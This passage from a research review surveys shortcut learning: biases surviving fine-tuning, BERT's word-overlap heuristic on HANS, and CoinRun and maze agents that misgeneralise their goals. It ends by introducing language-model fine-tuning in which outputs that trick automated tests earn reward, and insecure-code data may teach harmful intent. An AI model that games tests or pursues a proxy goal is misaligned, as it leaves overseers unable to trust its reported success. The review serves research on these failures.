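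This explanation is an inference, because Lubana and colleagues didn't retrain their networks on randomly placed boxes. The two cases also differ in pretraining, in whether the first training set contained conflict images, and in how the researchers fitted the new layer.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing it in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They added a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and then adapted the network to other image datasets. They measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified image made the network misclassify it.

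| Images used to adapt the network | New last layer only | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Sensitivity persists | Persists, but less |
| Squares spread evenly over the classes | Not fully removed | Removed |

The right-hand column supports the inference, since the same kind of fine-tuning removed the sensitivity only when the data contained the square and it was unrelated to the label. The left-hand column shows that training a new last layer on balanced data does not always remove the sensitivity, possibly because the frozen activations mix the square with useful information, like the neurons in the skin-lesion network that responded to both the lesion and the patch.

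Salman and colleagues also found this with more natural features. In one experiment, they first trained a network on photographs that showed people with dogs but never with cats. Fine-tuning it on photographs without people left it highly sensitive to people, whether the fine-tuning changed one layer or all. In another experiment, they trained a network on portraits in which men were mostly old and women mostly young, then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. The network still tended to classify men as old.

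Their explanation for shortcut-free data comes from a linear classifier. With the usual loss, one example x with label y (0 or 1) contributes the gradient

(p − y) · x

where p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. Every update therefore adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, and a direction that no fine-tuning input contains keeps its old weight for good. For a deep network this is only a rough guide. In the box experiment, for example, the pixels that a box would cover still contain parts of the photograph, so fine-tuning does change the weights attached to them.

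Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about fine-tuning. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to classify gender in celebrity portraits, fine-tuned all its layers on other attributes, and compared it with networks pretrained on less gendered tasks such as spotting hats. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained network was more biased than every comparison network on four of eleven attributes. The extra bias disappeared as the fine-tuning set grew, at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

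Raising women's share of the fine-tuning images with the attribute from 20 to 30 percent also cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistence because they froze most layers. Freezing can't be the whole reason, because the sensitivity to people and to yellow squares also survived full fine-tuning on images without them. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on portraits, which always show someone's gender, so their data could correct the network's use of it.

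### When preserving features helps and when it hurts

Fine-tuning leaves some directions unchanged, which can also cause the opposite problem. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new last layer, using networks whose pretrained features were good. The comparison used average accuracy on images like the fine-tuning data and on ten shifted test sets, such as photographs for a network fine-tuned on sketches.

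| Method | Similar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| New last layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss on shifted images with a two-layer linear network. The new last layer starts from random weights, so its early errors are large, and these errors change the feature extractor along with the last layer. The extractor changes only in directions that the fine-tuning inputs contain. The last layer adapts to the changed features, but inputs from other directions still produce the old ones, which no longer suit it. They call this feature distortion and prove that, under their assumptions, the error outside the training directions stays above a fixed amount throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it.

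Fitting the last layer first makes the early errors smaller. On one dataset of animals, this reduced the average change in the features by a factor of about 20. How much preserving features helps depends on their quality and the size of the shift. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning was more accurate on the shifted animal images than training only a new last layer (71 against 66 percent). It was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to resemble CIFAR-10 closely (92.3 against 82.7 percent).

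The two-step method did poorly in Lubana and colleagues' box experiment. In the 90 percent case, it scored 19.8 percent with random boxes, compared with 49.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate. This is probably because a method designed to change the features as little as possible also preserves the ones that respond to the box. If the fine-tuning data don't test either the good pretrained features or the unwanted shortcut, they provide no signal for keeping one and removing the other.

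### Whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut or hides it

Lubana and colleagues measured only the output, so their successful networks may have lost the box feature or just stopped using it. The invariance part of their loss should make the box harder to decode, since it brings together the class averages with and without boxes, but they didn't fit a probe to check.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tracked an attention head that responds to text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. The head behaved this way on 123 images before fine-tuning, and on 121 of those after the researchers fine-tuned every layer. The overall rate of this behaviour rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.5 percent. These figures describe one head and don't measure the network's diagnoses.

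Unlike the box-free photographs, the X-ray data still contained the shortcut. Hospitals differ in both their annotations and their disease rates, so the annotations in the corner helped to predict disease, and nothing in fine-tuning pushed the network to stop using them. The researchers recommend training on images without annotations so that the network never learns the shortcut, or penalising the head directly. The box experiment suggests that removing the annotations only for fine-tuning would be less effective, because a network that had never seen a box ignored it, while a fine-tuned one usually did not.

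Fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) studied three language models trained to follow instructions, after fine-tuning them on classification tasks. They subtracted each model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and used singular value decomposition to split the difference into simple components, ordered by size. Dropping the smaller components reduced the performance gap between groups by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, the online comments dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

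Keeping the smallest components or a random selection instead did not explain the effect, and neither did limiting the number of components during training. When the fine-tuning data contained only a shortcut to learn, dropping components returned the model to its behaviour before fine-tuning. This suggests that, at least in these models, fine-tuning added the shortcut to the weights in a separable form and did not overwrite what the model could already do. Sun and Troitskii call the evidence preliminary.

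## Sentence pairs: equal test scores, different rules

A well-studied example of a shortcut learned in fine-tuning comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MultiNLI, one of the benchmarks used earlier for last-layer retraining, has 392,702 training pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise.

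The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". The core feature is who did what to whom. The shortcut is word overlap, because the label is usually entailment when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Both hypotheses contain the same words, so a network that uses only overlap labels both as entailment. This makes the pair with "The doctor paid the actor" a conflict input.

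McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the shortcut works in the MultiNLI training set. Among pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89 percent of the time. The 261 conflict pairs are only 0.07 percent of the training set, so getting them wrong barely lowers a network's training accuracy. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a network can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first.

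### The HANS test set

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three versions of the shortcut, each narrower than the one before.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Accept any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
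| Accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, HANS has five templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 sentence pairs generated from each template. Nearly every noun could plausibly be the subject or object of every verb, so a network couldn't find the answer by judging which event was more likely. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

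They then trained four networks on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was among the best at the time. All four classified the hypothesis as following from the premise in nearly every HANS pair. On passive sentences, BERT scored 100 percent when the hypothesis follows and 0 percent when it doesn't, the same as a network in the study that can't represent word order. BERT also scored 0 percent on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

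The pairs are not too hard for people. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97 percent. Online workers averaged only 76 percent, but they scored 75 percent when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77 percent when it didn't, so the overlap rule probably didn't cause their errors.

BERT probably contained the information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that it could distinguish subjects from objects before fine-tuning, and they think fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset is unlikely to have removed this ability. But they did not probe the fine-tuned network, and the experiments on coloured shapes showed that training can make an unused feature harder to decode.

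### One hundred copies of BERT

A single network's results may reflect chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the training examples.

On the standard MultiNLI development set, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies agreed on 93.1 percent of the answers on average. On the HANS pairs that contradict the broad overlap rule, they scored between 5 and 55 percent. The range was wider for some sentence types.

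| Conflict pairs, by sentence type | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The 0 percent on swapped sentences in the original HANS experiment was therefore at the bottom of the range. On passives, however, the copies hardly varied. Even those that got most swaps right accepted "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Each copy had learned a mixture of rules that covered some sentence types and not others, so a single number for "reliance on overlap" can't show which types a copy handles correctly.

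McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that BERT is equally likely to reach, so small random differences early in training decide which one a copy ends up in. Standard test accuracy can't show which one the copy reached.

### Groups of copies with similar rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for those low points directly. They took the same 100 copies and measured the loss along the straight line between each pair, as in the experiments with added boxes. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

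gap(θ₁, θ₂) = largest barrier between any two points on the line from θ₁ to θ₂

This catches bumps that a comparison with the two ends would miss. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero, but the rise from 0.40 to 0.48 in the middle gives a gap of 0.08.

The copies fell into two groups, with small gaps within each group and larger gaps between them. The 12 copies in the smaller group averaged 9.6 percent on the overlap conflicts, while the other 88 averaged 30.1 percent. The 12 also averaged slightly lower on MultiNLI, at 83.9 percent against 84.4 percent.

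The larger group had not simply learned the core feature, since its average of 30.1 percent is well below chance and the copies that did well on the conflicts for complete clauses tended to be in the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group uses syntax in a different shortcut, accepting any clause that the premise contains.

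*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes splitting the copies by overlap score as essentially equivalent to splitting them by connectivity. The figures above support a somewhat weaker claim. Overlap scores in the larger group still have a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 12 for all 100 copies, and group membership explains only about 30 percent of the variance, by a rough calculation from the group averages.

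More training may not have been enough to move the copies out of the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues tracked copies during training on another task, recognising whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted to the better group, but those near the centre of the worse group moved deeper into it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two groups on that task differed by only about one point on the test with scrambled word order (F1 scores of 43.6 and 42.4).

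The grouping seems to depend on the starting weights of the last layer. When the researchers used Kumar and colleagues' two-step method, which fits the last layer before fine-tuning the rest, the barriers shrank and the clear groups disappeared. But the overlap scores changed only slightly, so shrinking the barriers did not remove the shortcut.

### Predicting which feature fine-tuning will use

The copies show that chance plays a part, but they don't explain why BERT tends towards overlap. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that it matters how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining and how many conflict examples the fine-tuning data contain.

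They measured ease of extraction in bits, with the same block-by-block coding that Marty and colleagues later used on coloured digits, so a feature that the model learns slowly costs more bits. To isolate the shortcut, they trained the model to separate examples with only the shortcut from examples with neither feature. To isolate the core feature in English sentences, they trained it to separate examples with both features from examples with only the shortcut. The comparison between the two is

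relative ease = bits for the shortcut / bits for the core feature

A value above 1 means that the core feature is easier to learn. Probe accuracy can miss this difference, because a probe may reach high accuracy on both features even if it needs far more examples to learn one of them.

The first experiments used lists of ten symbols and a small network trained from scratch. The shortcut was the presence of the symbol 2, which took about 400 bits. When the core feature was the presence of the symbol 1, which took about 300 bits, the network made no errors once conflict examples made up 0.1 percent of the training set. When the core feature was whether the first and last symbols matched, which took nearly 400,000 bits, the network still followed the shortcut even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

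The experiments with pretrained models used grammar. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the core feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, "teachers". The shortcut is that the noun just before the verb, "lawyer", is singular. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the shortcut in place, so it becomes a conflict example. Lovering and colleagues made 20 datasets of this kind, each with its own pair of features, and varied the share of conflict examples from 0 to 50 percent. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99).

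The easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer conflict examples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease and the number of examples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a BERT variant with more pretraining) and −0.67 for Google's T5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the core feature was easier, T5 used it even if the two features always agreed in the fine-tuning data. This is the opposite of the Dominoes result and suggests that pretraining can make the core feature the simple one.

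The difference between the two bit counts, which is the quantity in Marty and colleagues' compression formula, predicted the results about as well as the ratio. As in the work of Marty and colleagues, the prediction rests on learning curves for separate features, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that ease of extraction is the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency when fine-tuning uses rewards instead of labelled examples.

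They also did not test the prediction on HANS. All 100 copies of BERT tested there had the same pretrained weights and training data, so both quantities were identical for every copy, yet their scores ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The two quantities may predict what a typical copy does, but something else must determine the outcome in close cases.

### Conflict examples and pretraining

MultiNLI's share of overlap conflicts, 0.07 percent, is lower than the smallest nonzero share that Lovering and colleagues tried. In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues raised the share to about 3.6 percent by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs, half of them conflicts, to the training set. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI didn't drop (84.1 percent before, 84.4 percent after).

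Because the added pairs came from the same templates as the test, the networks could have memorised the templates. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six of the 30 sentence types out of the added pairs and testing on those six. These are BERT's results from one of the five runs.

| Premise and hypothesis | Does it follow? | MultiNLI only | With other HANS types added |
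|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 100% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | No | 50% | 100% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. / The managers heard the secretary. | No | 2% | 10% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | Yes | 100% | 3% |
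| The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. / The judges saw the athlete. | Yes | 98% | 20% |
| The actor and the professor shouted. / The professor shouted. | Yes | 98% | 38% |

BERT classified all the swapped sentences correctly without having trained on any, so what it learned did transfer. But it also began to reject hypotheses that do follow, and its average over these six types fell from 58 to 45 percent. In another experiment, BERT scored 0 percent on passive premises whose hypothesis follows, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that it had learned to reject the hypothesis whenever the premise was passive. The conflict examples weakened the overlap rule, but BERT partly replaced it with new shortcuts. The added pairs also helped on an outside dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), dramatically for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

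More pretraining seems to change which feature a model prefers. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentence tasks where a grammatical feature, such as a main verb ending in "-ing", always agreed with a surface feature, such as "the" coming before "a". Then they tested the models on sentences where the two features conflicted.

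Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label, so they did represent those features. But they still chose the surface feature when both were available. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words preferred the grammatical features with some regularity. Some tests replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the fine-tuning data with conflict examples. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to choose the grammatical feature, and the one with the most pretraining needed few or none.

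The BERT copies fit this pattern. Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned RoBERTa models did significantly better than BERT on the overlap conflicts and didn't form clear groups. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The old shortcut is still easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026), which introduces a method for finding and correcting shortcuts in text classifiers, fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way and got 84.6 percent on MultiNLI, 52.4 percent on HANS as a whole and 9.5 percent on the overlap conflicts. The correction raised the score on the overlap conflicts to 54.3 percent and lowered the MultiNLI score by about one point. The corrected score on the conflicts is still close to guessing, and the three training runs varied widely (a spread of 18.9 points).

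There is less evidence on newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned models from two openly available families, LLaMA and Qwen, on a small part of MultiNLI. Using natural-language statements about the task as a training signal improved HANS accuracy for both, mainly on pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. So ordinary fine-tuning must have left both models accepting some conflict pairs that they could have learned to reject. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to measure what it calls a blind spot in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

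Word overlap may affect language models outside HANS too. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on inference pairs with less overlap and longer sentences, and suggested that high overlap may explain their strong results on metaphors. This is a correlation, and pairs with little overlap may be harder for other reasons. These experiments don't establish how the strongest models of 2026 would do on HANS. Scores from models fine-tuned on MultiNLI may not predict how a model prompted without that fine-tuning would do, because its weights haven't been adjusted to the dataset's imbalance.

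## CoinRun and maze agents: two goals that agree in training

Unlike the networks described so far, which output labels, a reinforcement learning agent chooses actions. Its network, called the policy, takes in an observation, such as one frame of a video game, and gives each possible move a probability. Training makes the moves that led to reward more likely. The core feature is whatever earns the reward, and a shortcut feature is anything that leads the agent to the same place in training without earning it. The equivalent of a conflict input is a conflict level, where the two are in different places.

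*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in levels unlike those they trained on, but use them to reach the wrong place. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, because another goal, called a proxy, may earn about as much reward in the training levels.

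### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

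An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, measured how often. Its standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, which would look like partial success if a baseline agent had not collected it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with randomly placed coins in some levels. Randomizing the coin's position in only 2 percent of levels made agents much less likely to miss it and run to the end, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), instead widened the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

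The 2 percent figure doesn't carry over to other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three grid games and varied the share of conflict levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. In two of the games, a mouse looked for cheese, which usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze in one and on a dish in the other. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, so collecting every key was a good proxy for opening chests. Agents followed the proxy until conflict levels made up about 10 percent of training in the corner and key games, and about 1 percent in the dish game. Training much longer helped slightly in the dish game.

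Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels are conflict levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly on every level then has an average reward at most α below the best possible. If 1 percent of levels are conflict levels, the shortfall is at most 0.01, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. The proof shows that such an agent can be nearly optimal on average reward, but not that training will produce it.

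Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels with the highest regret, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that walks past the cheese has high regret on conflict levels, so the method selects more of these levels without needing labels. *Just Train Twice* uses a classifier's mistakes in a similar way. Regret is a better guide than low reward because an unsolvable level has zero regret.

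In the corner game, agents trained with every regret-based method tested avoided the proxy when 1 percent of levels were conflict levels. With the most advanced method, which also edits levels and computes the best possible reward exactly, agents avoided the proxy in all three games at every nonzero share of conflict levels tested. But the exact best reward is rarely available, and when the same method estimated it from the agent's past scores in the key game, it did worse than ordinary training. If training contains no conflict levels, the method has none to select unless its edits create some.

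### One network, two proxies

The CoinRun agent had two outputs, an actor and a critic, that shared an image-processing network. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

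They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped there, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither relied on the coin. Different outputs of the same network can therefore rely on different features.

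### The mouse that sometimes goes to the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained mouse agents in mazes where the cheese was always in a square region at the top right. They varied the size of this region and found that location still influenced the agents until the region was quite large. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights.

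Researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region where it was placed in training and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. In the rest, it went to the corner or to neither.

This agent did much better than the CoinRun agent, probably because its two goals never agreed completely. Going to the top-right region brought it near the cheese, but it still had to find the cheese among up to 25 squares. Du's networks faced a similar task when the digit narrowed the options and they needed the photograph to choose between them. The agents trained with regions of 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 squares, which nearly determine the cheese's location, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

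Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the maze alone whether the agent would reach the cheese. They used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the separation point to the cheese.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
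| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight line to the cheese | 81.7% |

The researchers conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. They also suggest that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the agent, because the straight-line distance helps to predict its choice, even though only the number of steps should matter to an agent taking the best route. That evidence is thin, since leaving out this distance worsens the prediction by only 0.7 points.

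### Editing the cheese signal

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113) whose activations followed the cheese when it moved.

To find out whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. At the square where the routes separate, this changed the agent's most likely move in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese. A stricter comparison, averaged over every square of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. The swap changed the move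 probabilities by 1.26 percent with random cheese positions and 0.88 percent with matching ones, while swapping 11 other channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent.

The researchers also edited the signal by hand. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, and the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the route to each target square:

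route score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where p₁ to p_t are the probabilities of the t moves. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are probabilities per step, not arrival rates. An agent with a steady 0.695 at every step would complete a 20-step route without a wrong move less than once in 1,000 attempts.

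Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also carry information about the cheese outside these channels. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually still went towards the top-right corner.

Another edit subtracts a whole pattern of activations. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, often as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy whose open path reached further into the top right. Adding this vector drew the agent to the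 corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. The two edits also worked when applied together, which suggests that the agent's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate in the network.

These edits are direct evidence that the agent contains a signal for the cheese and that the signal affects its moves without always deciding them. It is less clear why the signal sometimes has too little effect. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, suggests that the cause may be particular channels that work poorly in unfamiliar mazes. If so, the agent sometimes goes to the corner because it fails to detect the cheese properly, not because it prefers the corner.

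Other agents may store their targets differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which builds on the maze work, studied an agent that collects several kinds of object and found no channels dedicated to a single kind. Adding the same amount to every activation in a channel could still redirect the agent completely.

### Whether "goal" means more than "feature"

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent has a goal. It takes the path τ that the agent followed and compares two explanations. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d, a fixed set of reactions to what it observes:

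p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is each candidate's prior weight. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger on average, and as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is also low. The negative logarithm of a probability is a description length, so the test finds which explanation gives the shorter description of the path, much as the compression theory compared rules for coloured digits.

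The researchers tried the test on a small grid. For paths that led to the place where the goal used to be, the goal explanation took 14.1 units and the device explanation took 30. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the goal explanation took 72 units and the device explanation took 69, so the device explanation was the better one. However, the researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

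On this view, a goal is more than a feature because knowing the goal lets us predict what the agent will do in places it has never been. The mouse finds a route to the corner in mazes it has never seen, and a cue such as "top right" doesn't supply that route. Some agents also represent the route itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), editing a game-playing agent's internal plan could make it form and carry out a worse plan than its own.

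*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Measures based on behaviour depend on assumptions about what a goal is, and measures based on a network's internals depend on what its activations mean. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which defends a formal measure, concedes that every policy maximises some reward function tailored to it. It avoids this result by allowing only goals defined on variables other than the agent's own actions, such as where the agent ends up. This restriction is sensible, but it means the measure still depends on a choice about what counts as a goal.

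The maze results don't require "goal" to mean a single target stored in the weights. A pull towards the cheese and a pull towards the corner, with strengths that depend on distance, resemble the 3-and-1 network with weights that change from input to input. The cheese channels may record only where the cheese is, with later layers turning that position into moves, so editing the channels can't show whether the agent has a new goal or the wrong location for the old one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities in language models by judging an agent's moves against both its actual surroundings and its internal representation of them. In CoinRun, the disagreement between actor and critic also makes it hard to say that the network as a whole has one goal. "Goal" is still a useful word for competent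 movement towards a place.

### Whether further training switches the goal

Fine-tuning often left the box shortcut in place, and goals can persist in the same way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained copies of these agents further on a different object. This gave 108 agents, which they tested in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

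The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers fitted a score to each object for each agent, assuming that an agent prefers the object with the higher score. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting. They also showed that preferences from the first round of training survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to favour that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one.

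Brown and Young describe this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the object's two features rises by

(target − current value of the object) / 2

The table works through an invented example with a target of 4.

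| Stage | Red | Cross | Plus | Value of red cross | Value of red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on red pluses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The agent has now learned to reach red pluses, but it still prefers red crosses. In the model, it would choose the cross about 73 percent of the time. Reversing the order of training would reverse the preference. The agent keeps its old preference because a feature that doesn't appear in the later training data keeps its old weight, the same explanation Salman and colleagues gave for image classifiers. The agents in this analysis trained with only one object in the maze, so they never lost reward by preferring the old object.

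The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and allows training on one feature to affect another. After the researchers fitted it to agents with one round of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used only one network design and one training run for each sequence of goals.

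Which feature an agent favours depends on the objects. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents usually favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour in an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

Training can replace one policy with another within a single run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the statistical theory behind Watanabe's trade-off between error and complexity to reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that agents move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a grid game, regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. But if a simple proxy earns full reward on every training level, its regret is already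 zero, and the theory gives no reason to expect longer training to replace it.

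## Language models: fine-tuning data with two explanations

The CoinRun and maze agents trained on levels where two goals led to the same place. Fine-tuning data for language models can be similarly ambiguous. Examples of insecure code fit both the rule "write code with security holes" and the rule "act like someone who wants to do harm". Automatic tests reward both programs that work and programs that trick the tests. The shortcut here is a rule for producing answers rather than a patch or a background, and a conflict input is a prompt on which the two rules give different answers.

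### Correct answers in models trained to be wrong

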